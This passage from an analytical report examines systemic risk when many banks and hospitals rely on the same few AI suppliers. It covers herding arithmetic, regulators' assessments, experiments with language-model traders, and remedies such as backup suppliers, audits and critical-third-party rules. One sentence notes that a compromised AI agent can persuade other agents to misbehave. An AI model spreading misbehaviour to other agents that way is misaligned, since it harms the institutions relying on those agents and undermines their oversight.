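| Chance that no bank sells | 11% | 80% |
| Chance that the price falls below $95 and the fund must sell | 0.6% | 20% |
| Chance that all ten banks sell | 1 in 10 million | 20% |

If all ten banks sell, the price drops to $90 and the fund has to sell $20 million of bonds. This lowers the price to $88, so the fund loses more money and has to sell about $6 million more. The price settles at about $87. The banks sell the same amount on average in both cases, but the fund is about 30 times as likely to be forced to sell when the banks share a model.

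This can happen without any malfunction. The company may really be in trouble, and a bank that sells at $99 does better than one that waits. A bank that tested the model on its own past trades would find nothing wrong, because the danger comes from nine other banks getting the same recommendation and pushing the price down when they sell.

A better model can make the problem worse. Daníelsson and colleagues point out that better risk measurement brings each institution closer to its ideal portfolio, and therefore closer to everyone else's. In the example, the shared model leaves the market undisturbed four times out of five. They expect such quiet periods to increase trust in AI and encourage institutions to take more risk, which would increase their losses when the market is disturbed.

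The same thing can happen more slowly with loans. In good times few borrowers default, so risk models rate new loans as safe. Many banking rules require less capital against safe loans, which allows banks to lend more. When defaults rise, the models rate loans as riskier and the rules require more capital, so banks cut back just as businesses most need credit. Banks that use the same model are more likely to cut back at the same time than banks that measure risk differently.

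The example exaggerates the effect of sharing a model. Ten different models would not be fully independent, since language models often make the same mistakes, and ten banks using one model would not always get the same answer, because their portfolios and instructions differ. The example also leaves out the buyers. A pension fund that follows other rules might consider $93 a bargain and stop the fall by buying. How bad herding gets therefore depends heavily on how much money is held by investors who do not use the model.

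### Warnings from before ChatGPT

Financial regulators were already familiar with this worry. In *Deep Learning and Financial Stability*, Gensler and Bailey (2020) examined what would happen if deep learning, the technique behind today's general-purpose models, became common throughout finance. They expected more accurate predictions and wider access to financial services, but also institutions that were more alike and more closely connected, partly from training their models on the same data. They thought existing regulation would leave gaps.

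Gary Gensler, then a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, became chair of the US Securities and Exchange Commission in 2021. Vereckey's *This 2020 paper details SEC chair's concerns about AI and finance* describes five ways Gensler's 2020 paper linked AI to future crises. In 2023 Gensler told the *Financial Times* that an AI-driven crisis was "nearly unavoidable" without intervention. This is a much stronger claim than the Interim Report's "could destabilise", and nobody had measurements that could support it. The AI rules he proposed that summer addressed conflicts of interest when firms use predictive software on their own customers, rather than the risk of a crisis.

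Danielsson and Uthemann (2023), in *On the use of artificial intelligence in financial regulations*, brought the argument closer to the Interim Report's concern with suppliers. They list the market structure of AI analytics among the ways AI can undermine financial stability, alongside malicious use, misinformation and misalignment (AI pursuing aims its users did not intend). They also expect AI to spread "by stealth", even if the authorities would prefer to go slowly, because it saves money and performs well. If they are right, regulators may not know how many banks share a model until the model is hard to replace.

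### What financial authorities have measured

The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, published an assessment of AI in November 2024. Regulation Tomorrow's *FSB issues fourth AI report* (2025) notes that the FSB named dependence on outside suppliers and concentration among them as key vulnerabilities. The FSB also warned that markets could become more correlated if many participants used similar models. These were judgements about possible risks, and the FSB did not count how many banks relied on the same model.

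The Financial Stability Board's next report, *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025), came out eleven months later. According to the report, new companies were offering more flexible products and competition in hardware had increased, which should make it easier to avoid depending on a single supplier. But global technology companies had also gained control of more parts of the supply chain.

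The report includes a case study on reliance on a few AI suppliers. In a press release, the Financial Stability Board (2025) sums up the vulnerabilities as criticality, concentration and substitutability. For a bank, these depend on whether it uses the model for essential work, how many other institutions use the same supplier, and how quickly it could switch to another.

The FSB proposed indicators for these things because most authorities had none. Insurance Journal's *AI's Growth Leaves Financial Regulators Struggling to Catch Up* (2025) quotes the FSB's finding that supplier dependence and market correlations are "particularly difficult to monitor due to limited data availability", and the authorities' monitoring was still at an "early stage". In November, Oezcan (2025), a member of the FSB's secretariat, described the growth of AI in finance as "not yet transformational" and noted that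 existing rules already covered many of the vulnerabilities.

Some of the best figures come from a survey that the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, another UK regulator, published in 2024. Three quarters of UK financial firms were already using AI and another 10% planned to within three years, as Treasury Today (2025) reports. The survey also asked about suppliers:

- Outside suppliers provided about a third of all AI uses, up from 17% in 2022.
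- The three most common suppliers of models made up 44% of all the model suppliers that firms named. For cloud services the figure was 73%.
- Foundation models accounted for 17% of uses.
- Only 2% of uses involved fully automatic decisions, and firms rated 16% as highly important to their business.

These numbers support the first half of the Interim Report's claim better than the second. Financial firms shared suppliers, especially for the cloud, but most of the AI they used was not general-purpose, and they rarely let it act alone. The 44% is a share of the supplier names that firms gave, so it does not show how many banks used the same model or whether any used it for trading or lending. The survey is two years old, and the use of AI has grown a great deal since.

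The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which watches for threats to the whole UK financial system, published its own assessment, *Financial Stability in Focus*, in April 2025. It covers AI in the core decisions of banks and insurers, AI in financial markets, reliance on AI suppliers, and cyberattacks. In one scenario, a weakness in widely used models leads many firms to misjudge the same risk and lend too cheaply to the same kinds of borrower. The committee compared this to the mispricing of debt before the 2008 crisis. In another, trading firms take similar positions and respond to stress in the same way. The committee presented both scenarios as possibilities and emphasized how uncertain the future use of AI was.

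A year later, the Bank was still trying to find out how likely the second scenario was. A parliamentary committee had accused it of taking a "wait-and-see" approach to AI. Sarah Breeden, the deputy governor for financial stability, replied that the Bank was running scenario analyses and simulations focused on herding, according to Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026). It was also studying how AI agents might affect trading, together with other countries' authorities.

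### Mathematical models of a shared foundation model

Theoretical work on this risk has advanced faster than efforts to measure it. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026) examines populations of AI agents that run on one foundation model and respond to one another's actions. Banks usually manage "model risk", the danger that a model gives one of them bad results. Nagaraj and Lee, who work at the US Federal Reserve but write in a personal capacity, argue that with such populations, the danger to the financial system as a whole is more important. When one institution makes a mistake, the others can normally absorb the loss, but not if they have all made the same mistake.

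One of their tools is the Hawkes process, a mathematical model in which each event makes further events more likely, as an earthquake does with aftershocks. In its simplest form, if each forced sale causes n further sales on average, then one sale leads to this many in total:

1 / (1 − n)

At n = 0.5 the total is 2, and at n = 0.9 it is 10. At n = 1 or above, the formula no longer applies and the expected total has no limit. A small rise in n therefore increases the total far more when n is already close to 1. When there are many agents and each affects some more strongly than others, a quantity called the spectral radius replaces n, and a cascade can still sustain itself once that quantity reaches 1.

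They also include sudden shocks that hit every agent together, so adding more agents can't reduce the risk below a certain level. By the formula for AI judges, a thousand agents whose losses have a correlation of 0.4 spread risk no better than two or three independent ones. So a bank that replaces one trading agent with a thousand copies of it gets much less protection than it might expect.

Another result is that cutting the technical connections between agents does not always contain an attack, because a compromised agent can also persuade the others to misbehave. All of this assumes that many institutions use agents built on one model. How many do, how large n is in a real market and how closely the agents' losses are correlated have to be measured, because the mathematics does not determine them.

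### Whether language models follow the crowd

The most detailed evidence on how language models trade comes from Hansen and Lee (2025), *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, a Federal Reserve staff study whose results go against the usual warning. The study repeated an experiment that the economists Marco Cipriani and Antonio Guarino had run with 32 financial professionals, but with AI agents as the traders. The agents used Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet from Anthropic, Llama 3 from Meta and Nova Pro from Amazon.

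The traders can buy or sell one asset, which starts at a price of 50. In the simpler version, its true value is either 0 or 100, with equal probability. Each trader receives a private signal, white for good news or blue for bad, which is right 70% of the time. Traders can also see what earlier traders did. They decide what they would do with each signal, and then one of them trades and the price adjusts. Hansen and Lee count a decision as herding if the trader would follow the majority of earlier trades whichever signal arrived.

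In this version, the price fully reflects earlier trades, so a trader's best choice is always to follow their private signal. The AI agents did so in 61% of decisions and the professionals in 46%. The AI agents never herded, while the professionals herded about 5% of the time.

The other version makes following the crowd profitable. There is only a 15% chance that any news has arrived, and otherwise the asset is still worth 50. The traders who receive a signal know that there is news, but the market maker, who sets the price, does not. The price therefore responds too slowly to their trades. Hansen and Lee (2026) give the full results in slides for a conference on AI and systemic risk:

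| Share of decisions | Professionals | AI agents | AI agents told how to decide optimally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the private signal | 50.9% | 97.4% | 18.7% |
| Followed the crowd | 6.2% | 0% | 47.4% |
| Traded against the crowd | 2.4% | 0% | 6.6% |
| Would not trade with either signal | 16.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Following the crowd was the best choice | 39.5% | 36.6% | 81.5% |

The agents avoided herding by making a mistake. In one session, earlier traders had bought four times and sold once, and the price was 62. Claude 3.7 ignored those trades and calculated that the asset was worth 70 with a white signal and 30 with a blue one, so it would buy with white and sell with blue. But four purchases and one sale suggest three more white signals than blue. If Claude's own signal were blue, the difference would fall to two. Each extra white signal multiplies the odds that the asset is worth 100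 by 7/3, so the odds would be 49 to 9, or 84% (83% after allowing for earlier traders who may have acted at random). The asset would then be worth about 83, more than its price of 62, so Claude should have bought even with a blue signal.

The same mistake probably explains why some agents in the simpler version traded against the crowd. After two purchases, the price in that version can reach 84, so an agent that thinks the asset is worth at most 70 will sell regardless of its signal.

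After Hansen and Lee explained to the agents how to make optimal decisions, the agents followed the crowd in 47% of decisions, nearly eight times as often as the professionals. Their average expected profit rose from 3.80 to 14.95 per decision. The professionals had received no such explanation, so the comparison is no longer quite fair, but it is more relevant to real markets because a bank that can roughly quadruple its profit by improving the instructions will do so. In their 2025 paper, Hansen and Lee described the agents as reluctant to herd even with this guidance, which is hard to reconcile with the figures in the slides.

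The four models are also old. Current models are much better at this sort of calculation and may well take other traders into account without help. If so, being better traders would make them herd more than the agents in the experiment, but it is not possible to tell from these results whether they would.

Herding for good reasons is not always harmful. When depositors withdraw their money from a bank that really is insolvent, they act on information that other people already have, and the bank's problems come to light sooner. But such herding can make prices swing further and force other investors to sell. Traders who follow the crowd regardless of their own information also reveal nothing new, so later traders may mistake copied trades for independent evidence.

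### What the experiment leaves out

Hansen and Lee define herding narrowly, as traders disregarding what they know and copying others. They explicitly set aside the problem of many institutions using the same model. Behaviour that reduces one problem can worsen the other. In the experiment, every agent had its own signal, so agents that followed their signals made different trades. Banks that ask one model about the same news all have the same signal, so agents that follow it will make the same trade without copying anyone.

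For a rough calculation from the table, suppose ten traders receive the same good news and otherwise decide independently. If each follows the signal 97.4% of the time, all ten buy in at least 77% of cases. For the professionals, the figure is at most about 16%, even if every decision that might have led to a purchase is counted as one. The consistency that stops AI agents from copying one another could therefore lead them to make the same trades when they have the same information.

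Institutions that use different models may trade less alike. In the simpler version of the experiment, Llama 3 followed its signal 98% of the time, Claude 3.5 37% and Nova Pro 38%, so a market with all three would have had more varied trades than one with Llama 3 alone. But in the version with uncertain news, both Claude models and Llama 3 followed their signals every time, so using three different models made no difference.

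Other experiments also have mixed results. Hansen and Lee cite work by Henning and colleagues in which language models set prices close to an asset's real value, which should mean fewer bubbles. They also cite del Rio-Chanona and colleagues, who found that language models' price forecasts varied less than people's. That is reassuring if the forecasts are right, but if they are wrong, fewer people will be on the other side of the trade.

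Small changes in wording can shift decisions too. When Hansen and Lee used green for good news and red for bad, the agents followed their signals 99% of the time. With the colours reversed, they did so only 51% of the time, and in a quarter of decisions they bought on bad news or sold on good news. The models seem to have picked up the human habit of reading red as a warning. *When AI Knows but Still Chooses Wrong*, an experiment on investment advice, also found that cues irrelevant to the returns changed what language models recommended. Slightly distorted advice to one investor has little effect on the market, but if the same misleading cue reaches a million customers of one adviser, their mistakes may not cancel out.

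### The evidence from real markets

Nobody has publicly traced a market disturbance to several institutions relying on the same general-purpose AI model. In June 2026, Hansen and Lee still described generative AI's market-wide effects as "yet to realize", so they studied individual decisions instead.

Daníelsson and colleagues give August 2007 as a real example of the mechanism. Over three days, funds that chose shares by computer suffered heavy losses at the same time, although the market as a whole was fairly calm. The economists Amir Khandani and Andrew Lo, whose study they cite, simulated a simple strategy of this type, which lost about 7% in those three days and regained most of it on the fourth. Khandani and Lo tentatively suggest that one large fund sold quickly, perhaps to cover losses elsewhere, and that this lowered the value of the shares that similar funds held, forcing some of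 those funds to sell as well.

This is good evidence that similar strategies can turn one investor's sale into losses for many others. It is weaker evidence about shared suppliers, because the funds ran their own programs and had developed similar strategies independently. The programs that Daníelsson and colleagues call AI-based were also very different from modern general-purpose models.

General-purpose AI could have contributed to some price movement since then without anyone noticing. When many investors sell after bad news, they may be using the same model, copying one another or agreeing that the news is bad. Hansen and Lee point out that researchers find it hard to distinguish deliberate copying from investors happening to have similar information. A shared model is another possible cause of the same orders. To test whether it was the cause, a regulator would need to know which model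 each institution had used, what information and instructions the model received, and whether the traders followed its advice. Ordinary trading records don't include that advice.

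## Ways to reduce the risk, and their costs

The 2025 Report's section on market concentration presents technical standards, audits and reporting requirements as ways to make an individual model less likely to fail. These measures would not prevent herding, which can happen without any fault in the model. The section doesn't cover what a hospital can do when a model fails anyway, such as switching to a second supplier or going back to typing letters.

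### Standards, audits and incident reports

A technical standard could require developers to list every company their service depends on and to test what happens when one of them stops operating. A hospital that uses two developers could then find out whether both rent space in the same data centre. The International AI Safety Report does not describe such a standard, but for the general idea it cites a book chapter on AI in cyber-physical systems, which combine software with physical machinery. It also notes that methods for measuring the reliability of AI systems are few and not widely used, so anyone writing a standard would have few established methods to draw on. If every developer prepares its models for the same test, they may all overlook the problems that the test does not detect.

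Bengio cites *Change from the Outside* (2023) by Deborah Raji, Sasha Costanza-Chock and Joy Buolamwini on audits. According to a summary by the MacArthur Foundation, they propose legal protection and accreditation for outside auditors, standards for AI products, incident reporting and mandatory disclosures. Legal protection matters because an outsider who tests a model without the developer's permission may be breaking the terms of use.

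*Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) compared audits in finance, health and environmental regulation and concluded that audits alone were unlikely to hold companies to account. New York City's experience supports this conclusion. A city law requires employers to have certain hiring software audited for bias, but the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, could find only about 20 employers that had published an audit. The law defined the software it covered narrowly, was little enforced, and let employers keep using a tool after an audit found it biased. An audit that found a dangerous flaw in a widely used AI model would achieve just as little if nobody had to fix the flaw.

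Bengio cites *Public vs Private Bodies*, by Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024), on the cost and complexity of these measures. They studied nine auditing regimes in high-risk industries to work out who should audit advanced AI. They recommend that public bodies take part directly in the tests most important for safety, especially those that need access to a model's inner workings, because the information is sensitive and developers' claims are expensive to verify. Private auditors could do other work under public supervision. A large jurisdiction such as the EU or the US might need hundreds of public employees for this, as it does for nuclear safety and the life sciences.

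Finding 300 auditors who understand leading models and would turn down a developer's salary would probably be harder than paying their wages. If each auditor cost $200,000 a year, the total would be $60 million a year, about a third of the estimated cost of training Gemini Ultra.

Audits also cost small developers more per customer. If an audit costs $5 million a year, it adds $5 per user for a developer with a million users and five cents for one with 100 million. A rule that makes each model safer could therefore leave customers with fewer models to choose from. CircleID's *Researchers Warn EU AI Rules Are Deepening Reliance on Big Tech* reports a related concern, that the EU depends on large companies' infrastructure and expertise to apply its AI rules and may give them more influence over those rules.

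EU law now requires independent audits of at least one general-purpose AI service. On 31 August 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act. OpenAI must also assess and reduce risks and give outsiders access to data (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026, *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*). These duties apply to ChatGPT's search function, so they do little for a hospital that uses an OpenAI model through the API.

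Incident reports can reveal patterns that no single organisation would notice. For example, a regulator that receives ten reports of similar faulty hospital letters in a week can tell that the fault is not a one-off. Financial firms in the EU already have to report major technology incidents. The first annual review of these reports found that third parties caused a third of ICT failures (Walker, 2026, *Third parties cause third of ICT failures, Dora report shows*). In France, 60% of major incidents have a direct or indirect connection to outside suppliers, according to Denis Beau of the country's central bank, cited in *Evropské banky v zajetí amerických technologií. Pomůže regulace?* (První zprávy, 2026). The two figures may differ mainly because a supplier can be involved in an incident without causing it. Neither shows how many incidents disrupted several firms at once or how many involved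 AI.

### A second supplier

A second supplier protects a hospital from an outage at the first one, as long as the backup is working and the switch succeeds. Suppose the usual supplier is down for a share p of the time. If the backup is also down for a share q of that time, and the switch works with probability s, the hospital has no AI service for this share of the time:

p × (1 − s × (1 − q))

The table uses a supplier that is down 1% of the time, which is 88 hours a year.

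| Backup | Hours a year without any AI service |
|---|---|
| None | 88 |
| Independent supplier, switch always works | 0.9 |
| Independent supplier, switch works nine times in ten | 9.5 |
| A company that both suppliers rely on causes a tenth of their downtime, switch always works | 9.5 |
| The same, but the switch works nine times in ten | 17 |

Even the worst backup in the table removes four fifths of the downtime. An unreliable switch adds as much downtime here as a shared cloud provider, but it is easier to fix because the hospital can practise switching. If the cloud provider causes all of a developer's downtime, adding a second developer on the same cloud doesn't help.

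A more thorough solution is to run services on several cloud providers at the same time. Form3, a British payments company, does this, according to its chief legal officer, quoted in *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties* (Wraight, 2026). An outage at one provider should therefore not stop Form3's payments. But the banks that use Form3 all depend on its software, and the Treasury named the company as a supplier whose failure could disrupt many financial firms at once.

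Backup plans can also spread an outage. Suppose developer A handles half of all requests, and developers B and C handle a quarter each and can take on 30% more than their usual traffic. If A fails and all its customers switch, B and C receive twice their usual traffic. Together they can handle only 65% of all requests, so 35% fail. Unless B and C give priority to their existing customers, those failures will also affect hospitals that never used A. A backup that works when one hospital tests it may not work when every hospital needs it at the same time, so contracts would have to reserve capacity in advance.

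At the prices given earlier, sending every request to two models would add about $5 a year per user, a small part of the cost. Preparing for the switch costs more, because the software firm has to write instructions for both models and retest them after each update.

A second supplier is much less useful against flawed answers, because the hospital has no reason to switch while the first model appears to work. The hospital could compare the two models' answers every time, but different models make many of the same mistakes, so the comparison would miss some errors.

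### Simpler programs and manual work

A program that copies the medicine list from the patient's record into a fixed template writes a worse letter than an AI model does, but it cannot leave out a blood thinner that is in the record. Its faults also have little in common with a language model's. The program can also run daily to compare the medicines in each AI-written letter with those in the record. This check would catch the missing blood thinner on the first morning, while a second language model might miss it.

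Such a program has to run on separate systems from the model, because a template stored in the same cloud would be unavailable in the same outage. It also cannot replace the model for every task. For example, a template can list a patient's medicines but cannot summarise ten years of notes.

Manual work is the fallback that depends least on technology, but it is slow. If a hospital sends out 200 letters a day and typing one takes ten minutes longer than checking an AI draft, a day without AI adds about 33 hours of work, or about four eight-hour shifts. Doctors can probably do the extra work for an afternoon, but they may not manage it for a week, especially if the hospital has reduced its staff because the AI saved time. For urgent work, the delay itself can be dangerous, as the Synnovis attack showed.

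Hospitals can prepare for an AI outage with drills in which staff work without the AI for a few hours. The drills slow down real work, so managers will be tempted to skip them. Staff who have never written a letter without the AI will be slow when they have to.

### Updates in stages

A developer can send a new version to a few customers first and to the rest only if nothing goes wrong. This works well against faults that appear immediately. If CrowdStrike had first sent its faulty 2024 update to 1% of the 8.5 million computers it crashed, only about 85,000 would have crashed before the rest received it.

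Rare flaws can get through the early stages. Suppose a new version leaves out a medicine in one letter in 1,000, and the first hospital to receive it writes 100 letters a day. The chance of at least one faulty letter on the first day is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 10%. Reaching a 95% chance takes about 3,000 letters, which one hospital would write in a month and ten similar hospitals in three days. Someone also has to notice the fault and report it to the developer.

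Waiting a month is risky if the update fixes a security flaw, because attackers can exploit it at every hospital still running the old version. They may even learn about the flaw from the fix. Cloudflare distributed its bot-detection file quickly for much the same reason, and that speed contributed to its outage of November 2025. Developers could release new features in slow stages and security fixes in fast ones, but a rushed fix can contain a fault too.

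Every hospital would rather be in the last group, after others have found the faults, so a developer may have to offer a discount to customers who go first.

### Open-weight models on local machines

A hospital that runs an open-weight model on its own computers avoids outages at the developer and the cloud provider, and decides when to install new versions. But it has to maintain the machines and install security updates, and its technicians may take longer to fix a broken server than a large cloud provider would.

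Suppose each hospital's local server is down 2% of the time, and a cloud service is down 1% of the time. With local servers, the average hospital loses more hours of service, but ten hospitals with separate servers will almost never all lose service at once. A region that can cope with an outage at one hospital may therefore prefer local servers, while a hospital that considers only its own downtime would choose the cloud.

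Local copies of the same model can still share its flaws. Cost is another limit. At the $15,000 a month mentioned earlier for a mid-sized model, a hospital would spend $180,000 a year on a backup it might need for only a few days. Several hospitals could share a server to save money, but if it failed, they would all lose their backup.

### Rules for critical third parties

Financial regulators have begun to oversee some shared suppliers directly. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, requires banks, insurers and other financial firms to manage technology risks, test their systems and keep registers of their contracts with technology suppliers. Three EU authorities collected these registers to decide which suppliers were critical, according to ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025).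 Their criteria included a supplier's importance to the financial system, its role in essential activities and whether alternatives were available.

The registers show which firms use which suppliers, so they are a good start towards the data that the 2025 Report found lacking. They may be less useful for AI, because a bank that buys software with a model built into it may have no contract with the model's developer.

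In November 2025, the authorities designated 19 suppliers, including Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft. According to Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026), a lead overseer can demand information from them, inspect them and make recommendations, with financial penalties in some circumstances. But many of the most important suppliers are American, and *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list* (Clancy and Pielichata, 2026) reports doubts about how much control EU regulators will have over the cloud providers, even though the list includes some of their EU subsidiaries.

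The British regime rests on a 2023 law under which the Treasury chooses the suppliers and three regulators oversee them: the Bank of England, its Prudential Regulation Authority and the Financial Conduct Authority. By late 2026 the Treasury had designated nine:

- from 13 July 2026, the British or European subsidiaries of Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle
- in November 2026, BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3

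These suppliers must test how they would cope with severe disruptions, report incidents in stages to regulators and affected firms, and assess their own compliance, as Compare the Cloud's *The Bank of England Now Oversees Your Cloud Provider* explains. Regulators can also order reviews by outside experts. The oversight covers only the services the financial system depends on, according to the UK government's *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers*, and financial firms remain responsible for the risks from their suppliers.

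Neither list includes OpenAI or Anthropic. Amazon, Google and Microsoft also train general-purpose models, but they are listed as providers of cloud and other technology services. A developer that rents computers from Amazon may benefit indirectly if Amazon's data centres become more reliable. But the rules would not cover a fault in the developer's own login system.

EU officials said at a conference in Paris on 2 December 2026 that specialist AI developers were likely to meet the criteria in future. Business Quarter reports that some had expressed interest in joining the regime, though officials gave no timetable. In Britain, a parliamentary committee called in January 2026 for the Treasury to designate the major AI and cloud providers by the end of the year, according to Morrison Foerster's *UK Announces List of First Critical Third Parties*. By mid-November the Treasury had designated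 cloud providers but no specialist AI developers.

British financial firms already rely on outside AI for important work. *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms* (Wraight, 2026) takes the figure in its title from a new survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority. That figure covers only the systems that matter most to a firm, so it is not comparable with the 2024 survey's figure of a third of all AI uses. It is better evidence for the adoption step of the four-step argument than a count of all uses, though a count of how many of those systems share a supplier would be better still.

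The designation of BlackRock shows a limit of these rules. Its Aladdin platform is one of Daníelsson's examples of a widely shared risk system. The British regime deals with disruption to a supplier's services, so there would be no disruption to report if Aladdin worked perfectly and many of its users sold the same bonds on the same day.

Both regimes also apply only to finance. A hospital gains if a cloud provider improves its service for every customer, but the financial regulators have no duty to find out which suppliers hospitals depend on. Oversight also costs money, and the British regulators are consulting until 19 January 2027 on how to recover the cost, according to Financial News' *Regulators seek views on how to recover cost of overseeing cloud providers* (2026).

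### Acquisitions and competition policy

Governments could also try to increase the number of suppliers by funding small companies. But Bengio points out that funding helps these companies grow, which makes them more attractive to large competitors who want their abilities or want to eliminate them as rivals. He cites Aguirre's *On Labs and Fabs* (2024), about alliances and acquisitions among AI companies, and a policy brief by Martens (2024) on AI and competition policy. A government could bar companies it funds from selling themselves for some years, but investors often back small companies in the hope of a sale, so this could discourage them from investing.

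If two suppliers with market shares of a% and b% merge, the Herfindahl-Hirschman index rises by (a + b)² − a² − b² = 2ab. When a supplier that serves 30% of hospitals buys one that serves 10%, the index rises by 600 points, and the chance that two randomly chosen hospitals have the same supplier rises by six percentage points. The risk of a joint outage rises only when the new owner moves both services onto the same systems to save money, because until then they still run separately. A hospital that had chosen the smaller company as its backup could then lose that protection without changing any contract.

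Many important AI deals are not full acquisitions. In March 2025, Britain's Competition and Markets Authority decided that Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI did not qualify for investigation under its merger rules, because Microsoft's influence over OpenAI had not grown into control. Control is a sensible test for merger law, but a poor guide to the risk of shared failures. If one company runs its models in another's data centres, an outage there can disrupt both, even if they are legally independent.

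Such deals can affect a small software firm's customers, who can lose access to a model because of a commercial dispute even when every server is working. In June 2025, amid reports that OpenAI planned to buy Windsurf, a small company that makes AI coding tools, Anthropic cut off most of Windsurf's direct access to its Claude models. Windsurf said it had less than a week's notice. OpenAI's purchase fell through, and in July Google hired Windsurf's chief executive and some of its researchers and licensed its technology, without buying the company.

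The EU has since taken a different approach to the cloud. On 8 December 2026, the European Commission named Amazon and Microsoft the first cloud "gatekeepers", companies with special duties because many businesses depend on them to reach customers (*Commission designates Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services under the Digital Markets Act*, 2026). Kirkwood (2026), in *AWS and Azure Face Scrutiny as EU Extends DMA Oversight to Cloud*, reports that the two companies have six months to comply. They must make it easier for customers to move their data and to switch between software services on their clouds, or risk fines of up to 10% of worldwide turnover. The Commission is still investigating how well the Digital Markets Act suits cloud computing.

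Easier switching could reduce dependence on Amazon and Microsoft over several years without requiring governments to keep small companies in business. But it does not replace a backup that is already running. The decision also does not cover Google's cloud or dependence on AI models.

### Fewer suppliers or more variety

There is a good case for relying on a few large suppliers. They can afford spare data centres and round-the-clock security teams. When a developer fixes a model behind its API, every customer can get the fix at once because there are no local copies to update.

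Large suppliers can still provide poor service. *European regulators warned financial firms face AI cyber crisis* (Clancy, 2026) reports calls for authorities to act on poor patching by large technology companies. Anthropic's separate service for government customers had better uptime than its main API in the two periods described earlier. A large supplier is also a more attractive target for attackers.

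The ten-hospital example shows how much more reliable a large supplier would have to be. Let H be the number of times worse it is to lose all ten hospitals at once than to lose one. If a single large supplier is down on a share L of days, the expected harm per day is L × H. If ten independent small suppliers are each down on a share S of days, it is about 10 × S, ignoring the rare days when several fail together. The large supplier is the better choice if:

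S ÷ L > H ÷ 10

If losing ten hospitals together is ten times as bad as losing one, a large supplier only has to be slightly more reliable than smaller ones to be the better choice. If it is 50 times as bad, because patients have nowhere else to go, the large supplier has to be down less than a fifth as often. Losing ten hospitals together is probably close to ten times as bad for services that can wait until tomorrow, such as discharge letters, so a single good supplier may be fine for those. The multiple could be far higher for sorting emergency patients.

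Whether using several models is safer depends partly on the kind of failure. Variety helps less against wrong answers than against outages. Where wrong answers are the main concern, one carefully tested model with a simple independent check may be safer than five models of uneven quality. A more reliable model does not prevent herding among investors. Only differences in their models, information or strategies would reduce it.

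To choose between the two approaches, regulators would need downtime and repair times for suppliers of different sizes, measured the same way. They would also need to know which organisations use each supplier for urgent work and how much worse the harm gets when several fail together. Drills could give a rough idea of that harm. If a region's hospitals practised losing one hospital's AI service and then several at once, they could compare the delays to patients.

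How often suppliers' outages overlap is harder to measure, because two independent suppliers may go decades without failing on the same day. Regulators could instead record the cause of every outage and check whether other suppliers depend on the company where it began. If 20 of 200 outages began at a shared company, the true share would probably be between 6% and 14%. A hospital could use that estimate to decide whether a second supplier was worth paying for.

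## How strong the evidence was in the 2024 and 2025 editions

The 2024 and 2025 editions gave good evidence that a few companies supply the leading models, but thin evidence that a fault in one model could disrupt many sectors at once. How much a region should spend on a second AI supplier depends on how good the evidence for such a widespread failure is, because the region pays for that supplier every year, even if the first one never fails badly.

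### From "consensus" to "could"

Bengio is more confident about some steps of the argument than others. The wording in the two sections on market concentration differs accordingly:

| Step | Interim Report | 2025 Report |
|---|---|---|
| A few companies supply the leading models | market power "is concentrated among a few companies" | the "consensus" that concentration is high "has continued to hold" |
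| Critical sectors adopt the same models | "increasing dependence on a few AI systems" | dominant models are the "backbone" of many applications |
| A fault hits many organisations at once | flaws "could cause simultaneous failures" | flaws "could lead to simultaneous failures" |
| Nobody has an established method for modelling the spread | absent | "little research on predicting or mitigating single points of failure" |

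The 2025 Report refers to a "previous consensus", but the Interim Report's section presents concentration as a fact and never mentions a consensus. The 2025 section doesn't cite a survey of economists either. The claim about market shares is still well supported, for the reasons given earlier.

"Could" is much harder to interpret, because it fits both an event with a one in ten chance of happening this year and one with a one in a million chance. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which writes similar assessments of climate science, uses "likely" only for a probability of at least 66%. The 2025 section on concentration has no such scale. Its closest statement to a forecast is that a few companies "will likely dominate decision-making" about AI, which is a claim about power rather than failures.

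Strong evidence for the first step can't make up for weak evidence for the later ones. Suppose an official is 95% sure that a few developers dominate the market. If they do, the official thinks there is a 50% chance that many hospitals use the same model for urgent work, and if so, a 50% chance that a fault would seriously harm patients at many of them. The chance that all three are true is 0.95 × 0.5 × 0.5, or about 24%. Certainty that a few developers dominate would raise it only to 25%, while better evidence on either of the other two claims could double it or bring it close to zero. Five of the nine paragraphs in the 2025 section are about the market, and only one is about how failures could happen.

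### No past failures among the examples

Neither section names a past outage or any other case in which several organisations failed together. Both introduce their examples as "scenarios" that people have proposed. The closest example to an observation is the Interim Report's mention of image generators that reproduce the same demographic biases, but those generators didn't break down.

Real cases of single points of failure were available. Criminals broke into Change Healthcare three months before the Interim Report came out. CrowdStrike's faulty update followed in July 2024, 20 weeks before the writing of the 2025 Report ended on 5 December. Bengio added a note after that date about test results for o3, a new OpenAI model, so the deadline was not absolute.

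The editions cover only general-purpose AI, which played no part in either failure, and this is probably why they omit these cases. The omission is defensible, but it left the warning without its best support. The CrowdStrike failure shows that one supplier's mistake can disrupt airlines, banks and hospitals on the same morning. It does not show that hospitals depend on AI models in the same way, but Bengio could have cited it with that caveat.

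The 2025 Report's reference list includes an article about a famous shared failure, but places it among works on loss of control over AI. *The Internet Worm* (1989), by the computer scientist Peter Denning, describes a program that copied itself from computer to computer in November 1988. The program exploited flaws in widely used Unix software and overloaded thousands of machines, mostly at universities and research centres. Computers that ran other systems were unaffected. Although the worm had nothing to do with AI, it clearly illustrates the warning in the section on concentration that a single flaw can expose many institutions to the same attack.

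### What the cited sources contain

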